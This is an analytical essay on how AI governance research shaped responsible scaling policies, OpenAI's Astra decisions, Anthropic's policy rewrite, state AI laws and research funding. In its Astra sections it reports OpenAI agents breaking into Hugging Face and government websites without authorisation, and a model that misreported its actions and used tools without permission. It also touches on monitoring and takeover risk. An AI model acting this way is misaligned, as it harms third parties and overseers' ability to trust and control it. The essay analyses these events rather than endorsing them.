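Researchers were testing models for dangerous capabilities before companies adopted responsible scaling policies. Early in 2023 ARC Evals, then a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could gain resources and copy themselves without human help. That May, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They wanted developers to test what harm a model could do and whether it was inclined to do it, and to use the results when deciding what to train and release. Shevlane's co-authors included an Anthropic co-founder, OpenAI staff, Christiano and Allan Dafoe, so company staff and outside researchers were already hard to separate.

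ARC Evals' contribution was to turn the test results into conditions for stopping. Anthropic published its policy on September 19, 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its proposal, but it credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired the policy. This is good evidence that the idea came from ARC Evals, since companies rarely credit others for ideas they are proud of, though an independent origin may also have made the policy look more credible. ARC Evals said it had been consulting several parties. It credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language.

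Most likely, researchers outside Anthropic devised the mechanism and Anthropic's staff wrote the actual policy, including the safety levels. But the outside researchers had ties to the company's leaders. Christiano had worked with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at OpenAI, and Karnofsky is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These ties make it easy to believe that the research led to the decision, but they also mean that Anthropic's leaders already knew the people behind the idea.

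Karnofsky's best-known paper on the subject, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, came out in September 2024, too late to influence the first policies. It explained them to a wider policy audience and allowed for clauses that would release a company from its commitments if a less careful rival was about to overtake it. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite of its policy.

Governments were also pushing companies towards something similar. The promises the White House obtained in July 2023 covered testing, and Anthropic wrote that its ASL-2 measures overlapped significantly with them. Britain asked companies to publish their safety policies before its November summit, and METR's proposal cites an earlier speech on responsible scaling by the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. Even without ARC Evals, therefore, Anthropic would almost certainly have published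 some safety policy in 2023. The chance that this policy would have included conditions for a halt was perhaps 40%, and the chance that Anthropic would have adopted such conditions by the spring of 2025 was perhaps 70%.

### How far the policies spread

OpenAI published its version, the Preparedness Framework, on December 18, 2023, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. METR had hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months, and it got roughly what it wanted, at least on adoption.

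Later in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Nothing enforced these promises. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, count 11 companies besides Anthropic that had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. Even if all 12 had made the Seoul promises, at least four of the 16 had not kept the easiest one, to publish a framework.

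Outside researchers kept advising the companies. GovAI reported a growing number of requests for expert input in 2025, including from AI companies writing their safety policies. Giving this advice is a good way to influence the policies, but it also means that when GovAI judges them, it is partly judging its own field's work.

### Anthropic's stronger safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so it chose to apply the safeguards without confirming that the model had crossed it. The new safeguards included classifiers (separate AI programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers) and tighter protection of the model's weights.

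In its review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that staff built increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with ASL-3. The review appeared in the same announcement that weakened the policy, so the company had a motive to show that the old version had achieved something. But the claim is specific and fits the order of events. Anthropic defined ASL-3 in 2023, long before it had a model that might reach that level, and did the work once it had such a model.

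Commercial caution would also have favored the classifiers, since no company wants its chatbot to help start an epidemic. Other developers have since introduced similar ones. Anthropic found the cost reasonable too, so this was a fairly easy test of whether the policy could bind.

The company also relaxed its policy slightly on May 14, eight days before the release, so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop theft by certain insiders with access to the systems that handle the weights. It may have been right that no company could do this yet, but it found the requirement too hard to meet and changed it before the deadline.

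The effect of the policy is not the same as the effect of the research behind it. As a rough guess, Anthropic had a 90% chance of having safeguards like these in place by the end of May 2025 with the policy, and a 40% chance without it. If ARC Evals had never existed, Anthropic would still have had a 70% chance of adopting a similar policy by then, so the chance of the safeguards would have been

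0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

On these guesses, the policy raised the chance by 50 percentage points and the research raised it by 15. Crediting the research with everything the policy achieved would therefore overstate the research's influence by a factor of more than three.

### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI's framework faced a harder test in the summer of 2026. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in.

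Under its framework, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a "Critical" model, it also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI said it would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

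The break-in and the framework both led to restrictions, and the dates help to separate their effects. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), immediately after the break-in the company stopped running its leading models in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release. The framework does not seem to have been necessary for these steps, since the company's agents had just attacked a third party, which was reason enough to take them.

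The August 7 announcement led OpenAI to monitor all use of Astra with tools, where it had previously required monitoring only for training and tests, and to apply its strictest security rules to work on the model. Many Astra projects were still waiting eleven days later. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitored. The written threshold explains why OpenAI singled out Astra much better than the break-in does, because Astra was not involved in the break-in. This is probably the clearest case of a scaling policy changing what a company did.

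The delay was short, however. On August 28 OpenAI restarted the largest training run it had held back. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. As evidence, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model. In simulations based on the July break-in, the earlier model went after systems outside its task in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI chose the tests and decided what counted as sufficient. An internal safety group advises on such decisions, and the company's leaders can reject its advice. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September.

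Later that month OpenAI decided not to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse at honestly reporting which actions it had taken and at asking permission before going ahead. It sometimes used outside tools and services without asking, when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model wasn't reliable enough to release.

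The written policy only partly explains this decision. Jain objected to how this model tended to behave, whereas the framework's thresholds concern what a model can do. The two are connected because OpenAI had written that a model at the Critical cyber level needs protection against its own unauthorised actions, and a stronger version of Astra would presumably be at that level too. But OpenAI had also said in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework, and that it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Jain's standard looks more like that new requirement than like anything the company adopted in 2023.

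OpenAI was under intense public pressure. According to the Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (NPR, 2026), the news came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. Sam Altman himself was calling for a slowdown. Pressure may well have raised the standard, but it can't explain why this particular model failed. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had released two other GPT-6 models only the week before.

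OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Businesses do not want an agent that misreports its own work, and OpenAI had less to lose by skipping this model because it was moving on to others that it expected to be even more capable.

There is perhaps a 65% chance that OpenAI would have shelved GPT-6.1 even without a Preparedness Framework. The tests deserve more credit than the framework, because without them nobody at the company could have shown that the new model was worse than the old one. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues had asked for tests of a model's inclinations, though OpenAI's researchers would surely have developed some by 2026 anyway.

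### What version 3 removed

Anthropic replaced its policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* on February 24, 2026. It had described the earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 does not contain that commitment. The table is based on Williams and Freund's comparison.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3 |
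|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic implied that it would stop if it could not keep risks acceptable | No such commitment |
| Future safeguards | Set for two levels beyond current models | Set only for the next capability level |
| Security against theft by hostile states | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A written case that the risks are acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A much higher threshold, and no promise to write the case |
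| Existing protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required, whatever competitors do |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

The new policy also drops nuclear and radiological risks and no longer mentions cyberattacks, which had only been a capability under assessment. Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic had come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Less than six months later, OpenAI slowed Astra because of cyber capability.

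Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but evidence this uncertain persuaded few people.

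Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness, and that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Firstpost quotes another statement, in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. In terms of the three costs, C had become very large at the higher levels, and Anthropic chose to accept W before any model made the choice necessary.

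Williams and Freund report another of Anthropic's arguments, that the old policy created perverse incentives. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold triggers enormous costs or a pause, staff have a reason to conclude that it hasn't. This is a flaw in the whole design, and it gets worse as the safeguards get more expensive. Independent testing would have been a more direct remedy than making thresholds less expensive to cross, although Anthropic says no established organisations yet exist to do such reviews broadly.

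Many critics thought that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reports that some outsiders now consider the labs' safety commitments worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't keep. Some critics recalled employees telling them the policy was binding. Anthropic's defenders can point out that the policy always had a clause allowing exceptions, but the clause grew broader over time, which supports the critics. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, widened it to cover any competitor that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. By 2026 the exception had more or less become the rule. OpenAI had moved in the same direction in April 2025, when it added a line about what it might do if a rival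 released a high-risk system. Fortune (2025) reported that critics disliked the addition.

METR had also allowed for an escape clause in 2023. A company could continue scaling if its rivals' progress was too dangerous and it had tried everything else, including campaigning intensively for regulation. It then had to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic could make this kind of admission in its new risk reports, but Williams and Freund doubt that a report would alarm anyone as much as a pause would. They also think Anthropic should campaign harder for strong laws if it believes the problem is collective. Axios reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a global pause in AI development.

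Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3 but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. Their view is reasonable, but it concedes a lot to the sceptics. If well-informed observers never expected the central commitment to bind, its adoption in 2023 was weak evidence that the company's conduct would change. Their view is also awkward for their own institute, GovAI, whose researchers had warned in 2025 about policies that let companies lower their safeguards because of what competitors do. Anthropic's policy, the most prominent one, then became more dependent on what competitors do.

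Anthropic has continued to revise its policy, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, less than five months after version 3.0. The company had always said it would revise the policy, and frequent revision makes sense when the technology changes this fast, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to say what the company has promised.

### Templates for law, or substitutes for it

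An older objection is that these policies were harmful even if companies followed them. It holds that politicians in 2023 were unusually willing to consider strict limits on AI, but researchers offered a milder plan that let companies keep building larger models and call it responsible. In this account, talent and money went into the tests the plan needed, and lawmakers missed the chance to pass a stricter law.

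In October 2023, METR edited its proposal after readers worried that it made company policies sound like a good substitute for regulation or for an immediate global pause. METR added that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that it did not intend them to replace regulation. Some supporters made a stronger claim for the policies. GreaterWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), an index of the debate, lists an essay from that month called "RSPs are pauses done right". That reason for supporting the policies no longer held after 2026, when the pause was dropped but scaling continued.

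The claim that the policies displaced laws is harder to support. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was stricter than the laws that followed, and its author introduced it even though Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their policies. The governor did not cite companies' self-regulation as his reason for the veto. Limiting the size of training runs never had much support in Washington. The policies may have diverted some researchers and advocates from campaigning for a pause, but they probably could not have won one.

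The usual reply is that the policies gave legislators a tested template. Anthropic says they helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice, and Williams and Freund call them a foundation for all three. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. The RAISE Act will require a published framework from January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The European code, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also calls for a safety framework. Compute thresholds partly determine which developers these rules cover, but the duties closely resemble METR's proposal.

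"Tested" is a bit strong for California, since SB 53 became law only four months after Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards. But legislators did have a dozen or so published examples, and companies found it hard to call a duty unworkable when they had already accepted it voluntarily. Without the company policies, there might still have been a 60% chance that California would pass a transparency law for leading developers by the end of 2025, and perhaps a 25% chance that it would have centred on published safety frameworks. As with the Nunn-Lugar Act, the research's influence is easier to detect in the law's content than in the fact that it passed.

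These laws make it harder for companies to break a commitment but only slightly harder to rewrite it. Under SB 53, a company faces fines if it ignores its framework, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies have also separated their compliance documents from their broader safety policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets Californian and European requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider internal practices, some of which go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. A company can therefore weaken its more ambitious promises without changing the document it wrote for regulators.

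Illinois has gone furthest. SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. METR listed third-party audits among its long-term hopes in 2023, and GovAI has studied how outsiders could check whether companies follow their frameworks. Audits should make it much harder for a company to break its policy quietly, but they will do less about a company that openly weakens its policy and then follows it.

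## Whether the successes came from broad strategy or narrow analysis

METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies is narrow work, since it describes which tests a company should run and what to do about the results. But METR wanted those tests because it feared a catastrophe, and much broader arguments strongly influenced that fear. The chip controls and the compute thresholds have similarly mixed origins. People who agree on the facts of these cases can therefore still disagree about which kind of research deserves credit and further funding.

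Some credit narrow analysis, because officials used supply-chain facts, thresholds and test procedures rather than theories about the far future. Others credit broad strategy, because concern about the long run led people to choose those questions, fund the research and spend their careers on it. Still others think each is worth little without the other, so dividing the credit is a mistake.

### What officials used

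Decision-makers used narrow results. The US government restricted the chipmaking tools that CSET had identified as hard to replace, lawmakers wrote thresholds in FLOP, and OpenAI slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out a specific level of cyber capability. None of these decisions required accepting an argument about humanity's long-run future. By contrast, no one has named a grant that Cotra's much broader forecast changed.

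But officials went against the published advice of Khan, one of the narrow researchers, when they banned the best AI chips, partly because they were thinking about where AI was heading. Narrow analysis therefore explains the limits on tools much better than it explains the ban on chips.

Crediting narrow analysis alone also assumes that the broad ideas were unnecessary, which is false if nobody without those ideas would have done the narrow work in time.

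### Who else would have done the work

Some of the chip researchers clearly had broad motives. Matheny had written about human extinction. Flynn had worked with Bostrom and Dafoe on a chapter about public policy and superintelligent AI, which *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) lists as forthcoming.

Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking, wrote in 2021 that the vast majority of this money had supported people who, as far as he knew, had no sympathy for longtermism and might never have heard of it. The broad motive was often the funder's rather than the researcher's. Another funder could have hired the same people only if it had thought of the same questions.

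Muehlhauser also found it hard to define projects that would clarify which goals were worth pursuing, unless the researchers themselves thought about the long run. A funder can hire any competent analyst to map a supply chain, whatever their motive, but it is much harder to contract out the question of whether a larger American lead makes a catastrophe less likely.

The table gives rough guesses of the chance that people without the broad motive, and without funders who had it, would have done similar work by the same date.

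| Narrow work | Other reasons to do it | Chance without the broad motive |
|---|---|---|
| A detailed public map of the chip supply chain by the end of 2021 | The dispute with Huawei and a worldwide chip shortage | 60% |
| Public estimates of how fast training compute was growing by mid-2023 | Engineers and investors wanted to predict costs and performance | 70% |
| Tests of whether a model could gain resources and copy itself by mid-2023 | Very few, because the models were far from able to do it | 10% |
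| A detailed proposal to halt development when models fail such tests, by the end of 2023 | Very few, because a halt would cost companies money | 5% |

The order of these guesses is more reliable than the numbers. The broad motive seems to have mattered least where armies, investors or trade officials already wanted the answer, and most where the danger was still hypothetical. The Trump administration began pressing the Netherlands over ASML's machines before Khan and Flynn published their paper, which is evidence against crediting broad strategy with the tool controls. To make a similar case about the scaling policies, someone would need to find a group that was testing models for self-copying in early 2023 for reasons unrelated to broad strategy.

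### What further broad research added

Bostrom and Yudkowsky had made the main arguments about superintelligence by 2014. Even if those arguments motivated the later work, that doesn't show that another ten years of broad research added much.

Muehlhauser wrote in 2021 that several people, himself included, had spent years trying to work out which policy goals would help, but it was not clear to him that they understood or agreed on much more than before. They did not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because the field now had more veterans and so more opinions.

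A reader with experience of long-term policymaking replied that hardly anyone had really tried. The reader had seen very little of the usual work, such as scenario planning and tabletop exercises, and had heard from people at several research groups that nobody was doing it. Muehlhauser answered that a fair amount of such work was private, and that it had usually failed to convince anyone who did not already lean towards its conclusions. If he is right, more such work would probably not have helped. But outsiders can't correct work they can't read, so the secrecy may partly explain the poor results.

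He did name some research since 2015 that he had found especially informative. It fell into three groups:

- work on AI timelines from OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, including *AI and Compute* and Cotra's report;
- CSET's studies of the semiconductor supply chain;
- Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy run by computer copies of human minds.

Much of the work on Muehlhauser's list is measurement and mapping, and some of it later informed the thresholds and the chip controls. But Hanson's book is extremely broad, and Muehlhauser valued the measurements partly because they helped with broad questions, so his list doesn't clearly favor either broad strategy or narrow analysis.

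Muehlhauser (2023) partly revised his view two years later in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*. He wrote that much had changed and listed policies that he now guessed would reduce the risk, including licences for developing the most advanced models, independent testing, incident reporting and off switches for large data centres. He warned that none of them had received enough scrutiny and that any could do net harm. He also disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board, without pay or shares.

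Chip export controls, CSET's best-known success, were not on the list. Muehlhauser, who had handled CSET's first grant, saw both pros and cons in them. He thought the controls on chipmaking tools helped keep the supply chain from splitting, so that later safety rules could apply to all of it.

It is hard to say how far strategy research caused this revision. Muehlhauser mentions recent advances in AI and a sudden shift in politics, and both would have made people ask him for policies whatever the researchers had found. But analysis did change his mind about American subsidies for chip factories and AI research. He weakly favoured them in 2022 and weakly opposed them by 2023, because he had come to think they would probably bring transformative AI sooner. In this case a broad argument reversed his opinion about a narrow policy, although he said more analysis could reverse it again.

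AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes a more systematic version of this check. The group's staff trace a proposal's effects through a detailed scenario of the coming years, and find that some proposals that look great at first have effects too messy to tell whether they would help. If such a check works, someone usually drops a bad idea quietly. This leaves no law or grant behind, so a search for changed decisions will tend to underrate broad research.

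### Papers and people

Muehlhauser was judging what researchers had found out. Dafoe (2020) argued in *AI Governance* that such findings are the smaller part of the researchers' value. In his asset-decision model, research produces assets, which include technical solutions, strategic insights, a shared view of the risks, and competent advisers with credibility and connections. These assets later help people such as chief executives, generals and heads of state to make important decisions well.

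Dafoe contrasted two views of where the value of research lies. On the product model, it lies mainly in written answers to specific questions. This model suits applied research with a well-defined problem, such as developing a COVID-19 vaccine. On the field-building model, most of the value comes from researchers learning the subject, gaining authority, training newcomers and helping them into useful jobs. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from something other than the written product. For AI safety research, he thought the product accounted for a larger share, but still less than half.

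Dafoe argues that nobody can foresee the details of a future crisis. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see that the world would need to control them. But when governments tried to agree on controls in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on espionage, the rules of the new United Nations, quarrels over Eastern Europe and the personalities involved. The most serious American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer, and Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it badly. He concludes that a plan written many years ahead is almost certain to fail, but that writing one prepares people to make a better plan when the crisis comes.

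Khan and Matheny went into government, and the final chip controls differed from their papers in ways that only people involved in making the policy could have decided. For the compute thresholds, the published work seems to have been enough on its own.

Career data is weak evidence against the 80%, because people who can win a competitive fellowship would often have done well without it. GovAI reports that about 60% of its alumni have settled into a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowships end. Jade Leung, who used to work there, now advises the British prime minister on AI, and Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice. But GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025 and hosted only 81 fellows. A fairer test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out. If both groups reached similar jobs at a similar rate, the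 training would deserve little credit.

Even that result would not refute Dafoe's estimate, because he also counts benefits such as prestige and tacit knowledge, which career data can't measure. He adds in a footnote that the product model fits better as problems become urgent and need written solutions. A series of influential papers after 2023 would therefore be consistent with what he wrote in 2020.

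The percentage is also ambiguous when papers and people add to each other's value. Suppose that good papers are worth 20 units if their authors then leave the field, that trained people without good papers are worth 10, and that both together are worth 100. Removing the people loses 80 units, and removing the papers loses 90. Dafoe could say that 80% of the value depends on the people, and someone else could say equally correctly that 90% depends on the papers. Dafoe also advises the field to concentrate on good research products, partly because they build the authority that he values. His claim is a useful reminder to look at whom a grant trains, but the number should be given little weight.

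### Complements and the scarcer input

The same arithmetic applies to broad and narrow research. In the simplest model of complements, value is the product of the two:

V = B × N,

where B is the amount of useful broad research and N the amount of useful narrow research. If B is 2 and N is 8, the value is 16, and it falls to zero without either. Each side can claim the whole 16, and a Shapley value would give each of them half.

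A funder still has to choose what to fund, however, and in this model the next unit of research adds more value when it goes to the scarcer input. One more unit of broad research raises the value to 3 × 8 = 24, while one more unit of narrow research raises it only to 2 × 9 = 18. So although credit for past successes can't be divided, it doesn't follow that a funder should divide its money equally.

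Successes that needed only broad strategy or only narrow analysis count against treating the two as complements. Washington's early pressure over chipmaking tools seems to have needed no theory about transformative AI. The founding of OpenAI needed the broad arguments and hardly any applied policy analysis, though it is doubtful that it counts as a success. The scaling policies and the ban on AI chips are better examples of complements. The policies needed both a fear of catastrophe and a workable test, and the ban needed both a belief that AI would matter enormously and detailed knowledge of chips.

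Some recent narrow work tries to avoid having to settle the broad questions. Saif Khan, who also mapped the chip supply chain, wrote *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* with Fist. They acknowledge substantial uncertainty about how much automated AI research will speed up progress, but argue that some preparation is worthwhile anyway. Their approach is sensible, but it still requires some broad strategy, because to call a policy low-regret, someone has to know roughly which futures are possible and how the policy would do in each. That is easier than predicting which future will happen, and it may be the most useful thing that broad research can offer an official.

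### Whether political will is scarcer than research

The head of CeSIA argued in 2026 that political will is now the limiting factor, and that another good idea, whether broad strategy or narrow analysis, would add little. He quotes Buck Shlegeris, who thinks that about 40 known measures, none of them especially hard, would probably deal with much of the problem if companies were willing to adopt them. In one set of risk management ratings by the nonprofit SaferAI, the best company scored 35%. A company that adopted every good practice found at any of the others would have scored 59%. That 24-point gap supports his argument, but no company's existing practices would earn the remaining 41 points.

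He also relied on an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt had put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world goes on roughly as now and about 7% under a strong international agreement. Greenblatt replied that he now expected a much smaller reduction, and his newer figure for the agreement is about 19%. The relative reduction drops from 84% to

(45 − 19) / 45 ≈ 58%.

That would still be an enormous benefit. But Greenblatt added that it depends heavily on how well governments carry out the agreement, and working that out is partly a research problem.

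Dean Ball fears that if advocates succeed in getting early action, it will lock in bad rules. The head of CeSIA answers that if the chance of an AI takeover is about 50%, doing nothing is far more dangerous. This argument supports measures that are likely to help, but not a rule that is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has warned that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can push people into racing and founding labs like OpenAI. The head of CeSIA partly agrees, but thinks the danger is smaller now that advocates have specific requests to make. The founding of OpenAI suggests this is too optimistic, because Bostrom's book had also made recommendations.

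Advocates also use research to make their case. The head of CeSIA cites one study of misbehaving AI models in all his presentations to policymakers, and he lists several kinds of research that he would still like funders to support. So he objects to the balance between research and advocacy, not to research itself. Green-Lowe counted 202.5 full-time posts in research and 55.75 in advocacy, which gives the ratio of 3.6 to 1. The head of CeSIA would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates for each researcher.

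If influence were simply research multiplied by advocacy, and people could switch jobs without loss, equal numbers of researchers and advocates would produce about 48% more influence than the present mix. Three advocates for each researcher would produce 11% more. Researchers may make poor advocates, which would reduce the gain. But advocates have to keep repeating themselves to new officials, while a good paper remains available for years, which is a reason to have more advocates. A moderate shift towards advocacy is probably right. We could infer little about the past from this, since an input can become plentiful because earlier funders paid for it.

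The head of CeSIA also argues that a crisis changes policy only if someone has done the groundwork beforehand. OpenAI's slowdown of Astra fits this argument, since the company already had a written threshold to apply when the Hugging Face break-in happened. But this was a company briefly restraining itself, and governments may need far more persuasion.

### Proposals with no visible effect

Lists of the field's achievements leave out the proposals that led to nothing. The best known of these is probably the windfall clause, a promise to share extraordinary profits from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues designed it to work like an income tax, with brackets based on profits as a share of world output. A company would give nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

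In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in a year when world output is $268 trillion. The first bracket ends at $0.268 trillion and the second at $2.68 trillion, so the company owes

0.01 × (2.68 − 0.268) + 0.2 × (5 − 2.68) ≈ $0.488 trillion,

or about $488 billion. Such a promise is cheap to make while a windfall looks very unlikely, and becomes more expensive as it looks more likely. A company that might have signed in 2019 has much less reason to sign now.

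No company is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* reported no known signatories, and Green-Lowe complained in 2025 that nobody had even drafted sample wording for a company's charter. Lawyers have examined whether the clause would work in seven common law jurisdictions in a series of papers. One of them, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, warns that the law offers no satisfactory remedy if a developer breaks its promise. The idea has also produced an organisation, though it has no windfall to distribute yet. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes it as a body that would hold the money for all of humanity and pay a basic income, starting with the poorest.

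OpenAI once had something similar, because it capped its investors' returns and promised the rest to its nonprofit. But it set this up in March 2019, months before the paper came out, so the paper can't have caused it, and the cap disappeared when the company restructured in October 2025. The foundation that now represents the nonprofit side has committed $25 billion to health and to helping society cope with AI's disruptions, as Nolan (2025) reported. That sum is fixed and does not grow with OpenAI's profits. Another early promise, that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, appeared to end in April 2026, as Willison (2026) found in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

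It is unclear whether the clause would have helped. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, sharing the winnings would make losing less painful and so reduce the enmity. With a lead of 0.2, cutting the enmity from 0.4 to 0.25 would raise the limit on the leader's caution from 0.5 to 0.8. But the critic worries that a chief executive who could decide where the money went would have even more reason to win. The original proposal envisaged a trust that the company does not control, which would largely avoid this problem.

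Other proposals stalled for different reasons. Since 2021 legal researchers have suggested that the US government promise not to prosecute AI companies under antitrust law for agreeing on safety standards. Muehlhauser included a version in his 2023 list, but Green-Lowe found two years later that nobody had drafted a letter making that promise for an official to sign. He also reported a common view that companies do not much fear prosecution and use the law as an excuse. If so, the letter might have changed little. Many people supported licences for training the most advanced models, but none of the laws in California, New York and Illinois requires a company to get permission to train a model.

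Some of the same people worked on both the failures and the successes. Flynn co-wrote the windfall clause paper and the chip papers, and Dafoe and Leung were also among the clause paper's six authors. Anyone who knew only Flynn's work on chips would greatly overestimate how often his research changes policy. The field-building model can also be forgiving, since it lets a funder count the clause paper as a success because of Leung's later career, even if no company ever signs the clause.

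A short list of successes doesn't show the success rate. Five successes out of ten serious proposals would be astonishing, while five out of 500 might be luck. Even the lower rate could justify the spending. If 500 projects cost $200,000 each, five successes would repay the $100 million total if they were worth an average of $20 million each. To make that calculation, a funder needs to know how many projects failed, what they cost, and how much harm came from any success that made things worse.

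Green-Lowe's catalogue of eleven neglected policies doesn't supply this either, because he chose them to show that researchers should do more drafting. It would be fairer to follow every proposal that GovAI and CSET published in, say, 2020. The follow-up would have to be long. Five years passed between *AI and Compute* and the first American compute threshold, so someone who checked after three would have counted that research as a failure.

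### What the next study is worth

Even a complete record would give only the average value of past research, but a funder needs to know the value of the next study. Suppose the first five studies of the chip supply chain are worth 60, 25, 10, 4 and 1 units, in order of publication. Their average value is 20, but the sixth study is probably worth less than 1, so a funder that used the average would overpay more than twentyfold.

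The field is no longer tiny. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024, and increased its research staff from 11 to 17. Its recent subjects include the cost of building data centres in the United Arab Emirates and AI's effects on the American labour market. These questions are useful, but banks, consultancies and university economists have their own reasons to study them, so other people are much more likely to do this work anyway than they were to test chatbots for self-copying in early 2023.

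The value of the next study can also rise, because more officials want advice about AI now than in 2019, and some of them have laws to carry out. For example, Illinois will require auditors from 2028, and somebody has to work out what they should check. A good study of that question would have readers with a deadline, which the windfall clause never had.
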